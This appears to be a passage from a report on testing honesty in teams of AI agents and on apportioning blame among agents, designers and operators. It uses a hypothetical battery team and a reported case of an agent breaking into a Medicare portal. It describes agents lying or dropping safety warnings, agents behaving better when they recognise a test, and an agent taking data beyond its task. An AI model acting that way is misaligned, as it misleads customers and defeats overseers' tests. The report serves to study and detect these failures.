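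5. **Agents' own summaries.** These include handover notes, progress reports and the reports of analysis agents. They help an assessor decide where to look, but an agent can leave things out, make mistakes or lie. One agent on the board announced that system restarts followed a regular schedule, and other agents soon showed that it was wrong.

Suppose the battery team's charging agent logs a temperature of 44 °C, while the charger's memory, which no agent can write to, shows 52 °C. The assessor should trust the charger's reading if its sensor works. The assessor still needs to examine the agent's reasoning and question the agent to find out whether it misread the temperature or falsified it.

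## Testing the honesty of the whole system

A tester who examines a team before its release can decide what each agent will know, then check what the team tells the public, while an investigator who arrives after an incident has to rely on whatever records survive. Researchers have developed tests like this for single models, but those tests need changes to work for a team.

### Honesty tests for a single model

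The best-known test comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, who separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a task that creates pressure to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement.
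2. Ask it about the same claim three times without pressure, to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
3. Have another model work out which position each answer takes, then compare the positions. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs count separately.

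Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and report that none of those shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Those models are now old, but a later experiment with the same design, summarized in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also found that larger models were not reliably more honest. Scores still differ widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

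By design, MASK does not test for omissions, so a model can pass while misleading people with true statements. A good score may also be a poor predictor of honesty in longer interactions. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no statistically significant link. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and winning depends on skill at deception as well as willingness to deceive.

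### Whose belief to test

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose treating dishonest reports as software defects. An agent has an "honesty bug" if it is supposed to report faithfully but makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at the time. For a claim p, the condition is

S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p),

where j is the agent's judgment, y is its output, and S is 1 if they affirm p and 0 if they deny it. The best evidence of the judgment is the reasoning that the model wrote just before it answered. If the tester has too little evidence, the verdict is "inconclusive", not a pass.

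This test would find no honesty bug in the original battery team's spokesperson agent, because that agent judged the battery safe and said so. Xiao and colleagues anticipate this problem within a single agent. If the agent's software drops an observation, the agent may form a mistaken judgment and report it faithfully. In a team, an observation can also be lost whenever one agent hands work to another.

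MASK's second step is therefore ambiguous for a team, because the tester could carry it out in three ways, each of which fits a different standard of honesty. The tester could question each agent about its own statements, question the agents responsible for the matter, or give the whole evidence pool to a fresh agent and ask what it shows.

### Three standards for a team

A tester could require that no agent asserts anything it believes is false, that the published statement matches what the organization believes, or that the statement is not misleading given the evidence pool. The table shows which failures each standard would catch.

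| Failure | No agent asserts what it disbelieves | Statement matches the organization's belief | Statement does not mislead, given the evidence pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents agree on a false cover story | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The summary agent knows of the danger and writes a page of true statements that hides it | Misses it | Catches it if the summary agent's belief counts as the team's | Catches it |
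| The decisive measurements lie in separate logs | Misses it | Misses it on most accounts of group belief | Catches it |
| An agent that knows of the leaks says only that the charging tests found no faults | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A manager stops the tests at 45 °C so that no agent finds a leak | Misses it | Catches it only if the manager's belief counts | Misses it unless some record of a leak remains |
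| An agent says what it disbelieves, but the evidence supports the statement | Catches it | May catch it | Misses it |

Checking every agent's sincerity takes a lot of questions. Suppose the agents exchange 40 messages with two claims in each. MASK uses five questions per yes-or-no claim, so at that rate the tester would need 400 questions to check the work behind a single customer answer. Sampling the messages would take fewer questions but could miss a rare lie.

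Testing what the organization believes takes fewer questions, because only the published claim matters. But the tester must first choose an account of what it means for a group to believe something. It is best to record that choice before the runs, since someone could otherwise pick the account that clears the team of lying.

Judging the statement against the evidence pool avoids the dispute about belief, but somebody has to read the evidence and decide what a well-informed person would have said. This standard also counts honest mistakes as failures, and a team could pass it by warning customers about everything.

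The evidence-pool standard seems the best of the three for deciding on release, because a false assurance can hurt customers whatever the agents believed. But failing it doesn't show that anyone lied. A tester who wants to claim that has to apply the other two standards as well.

### What developers' rules require

The operator of a team of agents might hope that AI developers' published rules for their models already cover honesty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out "high standards of honesty" for the model, along with the limits on deceiving users described earlier. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* complains that the document "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This criticism is broad, and a general duty of honesty could extend to messages between agents even if the rules contain little about them.

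OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that the spec includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality, and that OpenAI tests how well its models follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "Chain of Command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In a team, an agent also takes instructions from a coordinating agent. The tester should find out what authority those instructions have, and what the summary agent does if the coordinator tells it to leave out the leaks.

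Both sets of rules govern individual models, but a team of sincere agents can still give a customer a false assurance. The operator therefore also needs a rule for the team, such as one that agents must pass on any result that could change the answer to a safety question, even if it falls outside their task sheets.

### Planting a decisive fact

A tester can find out whether such a rule works by giving one agent a fact that should change the public statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a similar category in MASK for single models, in which the model privately receives specific facts and encouragement to tell the user something else. The tester doesn't have to ask what the model believes, because the facts are in the model's context.

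For the battery team, the test could go as follows:

1. **Choose the fact.** Use an invented battery, so that no model can know the answer from its training. Tell every agent that fast charging warms it to 52 °C, and put the record of leaks at 50 °C only in the heat agent's log.
2. **Check that the fact is decisive.** A single agent should usually call the battery unsafe when it has all the facts, and should rarely do so without the leak record.
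3. **Run the team under varied pressure.** Use a neutral request, a sales target, a tight deadline and a manager who wants good news. Have both customers and inspectors ask the question. The pressure must not give the agents new evidence. If the manager claims that the leaks were a measurement error, an agent that believes him is no longer being dishonest.
4. **Classify the public statement.** Separate answers that disclose the danger from those that evade the question, omit the danger or deny it.
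5. **Find where the fact disappeared.** Compare the heat agent's log with its report, the summary page and the final answer. Then question copies of the agents to find out whether any of them knew that the answer was false.
6. **Run the comparisons.** Give one agent all the material and the same question under the same pressure. Also run the team without the leak record, to see how often it warns customers for no reason.

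Without the second step, a tester could blame a team for missing a danger that no agent would have recognized anyway. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had a model generate 200 tasks in which a group has to combine its members' facts. They kept only the 57 tasks in which agents with all the facts chose correctly at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own share did so at most 20% of the time.

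The finished benchmark has 65 tasks. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use new facts once another agent mentioned them, but they seldom asked whether others knew something they didn't. So if a planted fact never reaches the customer, that is weak evidence of dishonesty.

The single-agent comparison shows how much dividing the work reduces disclosure. It is worth including because Shen and colleagues found that teams can behave worse than single agents. Suppose the single agent discloses the leaks in 96 of 100 runs and the team in 62. The gap is 34 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 44. As at Helios, this comparison can't show what caused the gap. Another set of runs, in which every agent on the team receives the leak record, would help show whether the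 team lost the fact or chose not to disclose it.

### Caveats that disappear along the way

Small losses add up when a report passes through many agents. If a caveat survives each hand-off with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of surviving is

- 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% after five hand-offs, and
- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% after ten.

Real agents can do much worse. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote reports for 120 UK parliamentary inquiries from the witnesses' written evidence. In each inquiry, the researchers had rewritten one claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a narrow scope. When citing these claims, Claude Opus 5 left out both limitations 20% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 65% of the time. Even at the 20% rate, at least one limitation would survive five such hand-offs only about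 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This is a rough estimate, because condensing a large body of evidence is harder than passing on a short report.

When Xie and colleagues misstated a procedural fact in lawyers' arguments from US Supreme Court cases, the same agents, acting as judges, adopted the error in only 2.9% of rulings. The correct record was available, and the agents may also have remembered the real cases. A team could therefore do well on a test with planted falsehoods and still lose the warnings that customers need.

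Telling the agents their duties helped only partly. Across eight models, the share of cited claims that lost both limitations fell from 47% to 33%, but telling the agents made no difference for Claude Opus 5.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the team passes 300 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still do this

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the team answers 10,000 customers a month, that could mean 100 false assurances. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

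These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and resemble the team's real work. Repeating ten scenarios thirty times gives little evidence of how the team would behave in an eleventh, so a tester should usually add new products, facts and kinds of pressure before adding repetitions.

### Results that change with group size

A test of a small team may not predict how a larger one behaves. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) studied this with a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. They gained 100 points if they picked the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, so there were just 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to pick each word given each memory,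 then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly.

With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance that a group settled on "African" depended heavily on its size:

| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Interaction between agents could reverse their preference. Individual agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A tester who stopped at five agents would have missed the reversal. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

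The agents in this game had no facts to report and nobody to deceive, and each group consisted of copies of one model. The models are also now old. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger teams lie more. Flint and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nobody should assume, without testing, that group size has a negligible effect on deception. The groups studied by Li, Naito and Shirado became worse at combining facts as they grew, which is closer to the battery team's problem. An operator should test the team at its planned size and a few nearby sizes, then repeat the test after adding agents.

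### Keeping a record of what changed an agent's mind

Tests would be easier to interpret if agents recorded why they accepted a claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed this in October. They use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that an agent stores and acts on, without claiming that models believe things as people do. The system keeps a record for each belief:

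b = (v, u, e, s, r),

where v is the strength of the belief, u its uncertainty, e the evidence for it, s the reliability of the source, and r how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" limits or rejects a large change if the evidence for it is weak and the message mainly exploits a vulnerability.

The summary agent in the battery team might strongly believe, based on a heat report that stops at 45 °C, that the battery is safe to charge overnight. An assessor who opened the record of that belief could see that the evidence didn't support it.

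The proposal also includes a check on agreement between agents. It gives other agents' opinions less weight if they share a source, lack evidence, show signs of coordination or come from a single cluster of agents.

The early results are promising, but neither test shows how well the check on agreement works in a team. In the first test, an AI judge rated 67.92% of one model's direct responses to 1,013 deception test cases as unsafe. With the prototype, 8.19% of cases remained unsafe, and the prototype wrongly blocked 1.00% of harmless cases. The second test covered attacks through tools and memory.

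A language model also updates these records, so they can be wrong or dishonest. They deserve about as much trust as an agent's own summary until a tester has checked them against behaviour. A tester can do this by removing the planted leak from the heat agent's log and running the team again. If the record still includes the leak, or the answer changes while the recorded belief doesn't, the record doesn't reliably show what influenced the agent.

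### False alarms, recognized tests and shared blind spots

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so more than half of the flagged answers will be honest. An operator can use the detector to choose which answers to review, but an alarm alone doesn't prove deception.

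Human reviewers don't settle every case either. Three annotators checked a sample of the parliamentary reports that Xie and colleagues had collected. They disagreed on the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations, with figures ranging from 14% to 85%. In the sample of court rulings, the AI grader found 15 cases in which a ruling adopted the planted error, but a majority of the annotators confirmed only 5. Testers should therefore agree on examples of a lost caveat before grading, and report how often the graders disagree.

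Making agents more suspicious can also cause errors. In an Anthropic experiment on groups of agents, one agent received reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. Newer models did better at this, but Anthropic warns that simply increasing an agent's scepticism would make it more likely to dismiss a lone colleague with a true warning. A good test therefore includes both true and false warnings from a lone agent.

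Agents that recognize a test may behave better than they would at work. Suppose they recognize 40% of the runs and are always honest in those. If the tester observes failures in 3% of all runs, the failure rate in the unrecognized runs is 0.03/0.6 = 5%, which is a better estimate for ordinary work. Ren and colleagues avoid placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and silly scenarios, because these can show the agent that nobody will rely on its answer. For a team, the tester can hide the planted fact in copies of real job files and search the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion. But developers shouldn't train agents to stop voicing suspicion, since the agents might learn to hide it from the tester.

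An AI grader that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of misleading answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those answers will get past both graders, but if they have the same blind spot, the full 20% will.

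Using a grader from another developer reduces this risk, though models from different developers may still share some weaknesses. Xie and colleagues used a grader from outside the group of models they tested and required it to quote the passage behind each judgment. A program then checked that each quotation was real. This catches invented evidence but not passages the grader overlooked. To measure how often the grader misses something, the tester can slip answers with known omissions in among those it grades and count how many of the omissions it finds.

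## Apportioning blame among agents, designers and operators

When an assessor has shown that a team of agents deceived a customer, someone still has to be held responsible. "Responsible" can mean several things. If a dog breaks a neighbour's window, the dog caused the damage, but its owner has to pay. The neighbour can fairly blame the owner only if the owner was careless, perhaps by leaving the gate open. If the dog belongs to the police, a senior officer who has never seen it may have to explain the incident to the public.

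The same four senses apply to a deceptive statement:

- **Causation:** contributing to the false belief.
- **Blame:** being a fit target of criticism or punishment for it.
- **Repair:** owing the audience a correction and compensation.
- **Explanation:** having to account for what happened.

Much of the dispute about AI concerns blame, and many people write as if whatever settles it also settles the other three.

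### Many hands and missing hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole. He proposed judging each official separately, by what the official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

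The battery team has many hands too, and an assessor also has to ask whether some of them can deserve blame at all.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns as it operates can escape that control. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, the commanding officer did not control its choice, and nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that sending these weapons to war would be wrong.

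Critics deny that the technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a gap opens depends on how people decide to assign responsibility. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), holds that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies.

The critics seem right about most false statements by AI teams. A manufacturer can predict that a spokesperson agent that reads only a one-page summary will sometimes wrongly reassure a customer, even if it cannot predict the agent's exact words. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites is not excused by being unable to say which visitor it will bite.

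### Holding the group responsible

Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a group can deserve blame in its own right if it

1. faces a choice between better and worse options,
2. can understand and judge those options, and
3. has enough control to act on its judgment.

He thinks many companies meet these conditions. Blaming only their members would often leave too little blame for the harm, because each member may have a good excuse. People could organize a company so that everyone in it always had a good excuse.

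In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems to companies, which can pursue goals and affect society without being human. He tentatively concludes that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to accept liability for them.

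The battery team would have trouble meeting Pettit's third condition. Its agents may be able to judge that a customer ought to hear about leaks, but none of them can change a task sheet or open the other agents' logs. The manufacturer meets the condition easily, because its managers can do both. So Pettit's argument supports blaming the manufacturer as a company more clearly than blaming the team.

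Blaming a team of agents, like blaming a company, could protect the people behind it. Hyska compares a group used in this way to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that conducts electricity around whatever is inside. A team of agents would protect people even better than a company does, because a fine costs a company's shareholders money, whereas a team of agents owns nothing and its operator can delete it and start another the same day. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly warn that legal personhood for AI systems would let people use those systems as liability shields.

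Pettit can reply that blaming a group doesn't excuse anyone in it. People can still deserve blame for how they designed the group or for what they did on its behalf. That is true, but it only helps if someone examines those people, so a finding against the group should never replace findings about the people involved.

| | AI agent | AI organization | Designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Yes | Yes, through its agents and rules | Yes, if the training or structure made a difference | Yes, if its instructions or inaction made a difference |
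| Blame | No for Sparrow; possible in principle for List | Possible for Pettit and List if it can judge and has control; no for deflationists | Yes, if it knew or should have known of the danger | Yes, on the same condition |
| Repair | Can correct a statement but cannot pay | Cannot pay unless someone gives it funds or insurance | Yes, for faults in what it built | Yes, and usually first, because the statement commits it |
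| Explanation | Can supply evidence | Can supply evidence through a spokesperson agent | Yes, for the training and structure | Yes, for the deployment and the statement |

### A measure of responsibility

Causation itself can come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for her is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. When she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

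Suppose the battery team publishes a safety statement only after its three testing agents have voted on it, and a false statement gets through.

- If all three agents must approve and all three do, any one of them could have stopped the statement. Each has degree 1.
- If two approvals suffice and all three agents approve, one other agent would have to refuse before any single vote mattered. Each has degree 1/2.
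- If two approvals suffice and only two agents approve, those two have degree 1, and the agent that refused has degree 0.

If n agents approve a statement and the rule requires m approvals, each agent that approved has a degree of responsibility of 1/(n − m + 1). With ten approvals under a rule that requires two, each agent's degree is 1/9, which illustrates the problem of many hands. The false statement would have reached the customer unless at least nine of the ten agents had refused to approve it. An operator can therefore reduce every agent's degree of responsibility by adding agents and keeping the threshold low, which also makes false statements harder to stop.

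The degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

The measure matches ordinary judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people played a group game that involved counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants divided responsibility within the group better than two alternatives, one of which depended only on whether a player's answer had changed the result.

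### What the measure leaves out

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what someone knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame. This is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

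Suppose that two approvals suffice in the battery team, that all three agents approve, and that the heat agent was sure the other two would. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the statement was false, its degree of blame for the false statement is

0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05.

But if the agent had read its own log, it would have put the chance at 90%, and its degree of blame would be 0.45. Chockler and Halpern leave open which figure to use. They observe that legal theories differ on whether to consider what people believed, what they should have believed, or even what they believed afterwards. For an agent whose task was to check the log, 0.45 is fairer.

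Neither measure accounts for an agent's intentions or the alternatives it had, and Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgment needs both. An agent that approves a statement in order to mislead customers gets the same figure as one that holds the same beliefs but approves it out of indifference. So does an agent whose prompt told it to approve everything, although it had much less control.

The calculation also treats the voting rule as fixed, but an assessor can add it to the model. Suppose the designer could have required three approvals but chose two. If one agent had refused, that choice would have decided whether the statement went out, so the designer's degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same as each agent's. The designer was just as much a cause before the rule was added, but the calculation could not show it.

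An agent's degree of responsibility depends on how the assessor models the case, even when nobody disputes the facts. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model, but it can be 1 in a model that records whose rock hit the bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later refinement that also considers which events are normal, because people are more likely to call an unusual event a cause. An interested party could choose a model that favors it, so the assessor should publish the model with the figure.

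### Tracing a failure to one agent

These calculations assume that the assessor already knows which agent did what, but the logs may run to hundreds of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent at fault. They collected 184 logs in which teams of agents had answered a question wrongly. For each log, human experts marked the agent and step responsible for the failure, choosing the earliest decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

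The best method for identifying the agent at fault gave a model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. Accuracy was much lower for identifying the step at fault, where the best method went through the log one step at a time and was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at identifying the step fell to almost zero. Most of these results come from GPT-4o, now an old model.

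People also found the work difficult. The three experts spent about 84 hours on it in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own first judgments. The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the logs from one team, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An operator could use such a result to decide which agent to repair first, but it would be weak evidence about which agent was responsible for a particular false statement.

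Later methods have improved on these figures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in October, reports the best results so far at naming the step on Zhang and colleagues' logs, but every method it compared was still markedly less accurate at naming the step than at naming the agent. Part of the reason, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, is that an agent may speak many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

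Failing to identify the step where something went wrong is a serious weakness in a case of deception. If a tool identifies only the heat agent, the assessor still doesn't know whether the agent misread a thermometer or lied about the reading.

Researchers also disagree about whether to look for a single culprit. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes each failure to one agent and one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines several perspectives on each failure, and also grades the explanation of what went wrong and what the agent should have done. The second approach is better for assigning blame. Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convenient rule for repairing software, but an agent that makes an honest mistake at step 3 does not deserve more blame than one that knowingly hides that mistake at step 40.

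A larger problem is that these methods search only the agents' log. In the original battery team, whoever limited the heat agent's task sheet to 45 °C did so before the log began, so even a perfect search of it would not identify that person.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In an Australian case, an operator answered for what it disclosed. The operator, OpenAI, was also the designer, because it was testing its own unreleased model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, someone had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data including non-public figures. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

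OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

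Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

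The four senses of responsibility are easy to tell apart in this case. The agent caused the breach, which Kwon called accidental. The company explained the breach and took on the repair, which included monitoring its models more closely during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company disclosed a later breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

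People are to blame for the delay, and judging their conduct doesn't require a theory of machine agency. People at OpenAI knew about the breach by August 12 and could have written to the government during the next four weeks. The risk of errors in an early report was a reason to wait, but a poor reason for saying nothing to an agency whose portal is still vulnerable. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI lied about the breach, and whether its silence was deceptive depends on why people chose it.

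Kwon's testimony is another example of the problem of many hands. He told the inquiry that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had therefore contacted their technical counterparts. This may be accurate, but it doesn't identify who decided to wait. The company accepted the criticism collectively, which makes it harder to learn whether one person overruled colleagues who wanted to report the breach sooner.

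In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a separate idea, from a government-commissioned review, for a new offence that would apply when a company's AI model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Such an offence would avoid much of Matthias's gap, because a court would judge the company's precautions without having to decide whether the model could be guilty. It is only a proposal, and its effect would depend on which steps courts considered reasonable.

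### Three causes of one false statement

Suppose the battery team again tells a customer that overnight fast charging is safe, but this time for three reasons.

- **The agent.** The heat agent reports that no battery leaked at any temperature. Its log records two leaks, and its reasoning shows that it remembered them and expected a warning to delay the product's release.
- **The designer.** The charging agent also saw a battery leak, and it reported this truthfully. But the designer had told the summary agent to leave out any fault that only one agent reports, so the leak never reaches the page.
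- **The operator.** Two weeks earlier, a customer had emailed the manufacturer about a battery that leaked overnight. A manager read the email and did nothing, although he could have stopped the spokesperson agent from answering questions about charging.

If the heat agent had been honest, two agents would have reported leaks and the page would have mentioned them. Without the designer's rule, the charging agent's report would have been enough for the page to mention leaks. If the manager had acted, no answer would have gone out. The heat agent, the designer and the manager could each have prevented the false statement alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

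To find the degrees of blame, the assessor has to estimate the probability each party should have given to its conduct leading to a false assurance. Suppose the figures are 80% for the heat agent, which knew of the leaks but might have expected someone to catch the lie, 15% for the designer, which could have learned of the risk by testing the rule, and 60% for the manager after he had read the email. Since each party's conduct was decisive, the degrees of blame equal these probabilities.

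The assessor should reach a separate finding about each party rather than convert these figures into shares of about 52, 10 and 39%. A worse lie by the heat agent would reduce the manager's share without making the manager's fault any smaller. The calculation also covers only a single statement, whereas the designer's rule affects every page that the summary agent writes.

| | Heat agent | Designer | Operator |
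|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Finding on blame | It lied, if agents can assert and believe; whether it deserves blame is disputed | Careless, because it did not test a rule that could hide a danger | Seriously careless, because the manager had a specific warning |
| Repair | None that it can pay for | Change the rule and bear part of the cost | Warn every customer who got the answer, and compensate those it harmed |
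| Explanation | Its log and reasoning, as evidence | Why it chose the rule and how it tested it | Why nobody acted on the email |

The manufacturer should compensate customers first, since it is committed to what its spokesperson agent tells them, and customers shouldn't have to work out which agent lied. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the designer. A court would apply its own rules to both the customers' claim and the manufacturer's.

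Different facts would change these findings. If the designer had chosen the rule to keep inconvenient faults off the page, the designer would be guilty of deliberate deception, however much or little it was to blame for this one answer. If the manager had arranged not to receive customers' complaints, the assessor would have to apply the tests for contrived ignorance. If the heat agent had told similar lies in tests before its release, the designer would also be to blame for deploying it.

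If agents can't deserve blame, the heat agent's share should not pass automatically to the designer or the manufacturer, because people deserve blame only for their own faults. Suppose the designer had tested both the agent and the rule thoroughly, the manager had never received a warning, and the agent lied anyway. The manufacturer would still owe the customer a correction, compensation and an explanation, but no person would deserve blame for the lie. Matthias's gap is real in such a case, but it covers only blame.
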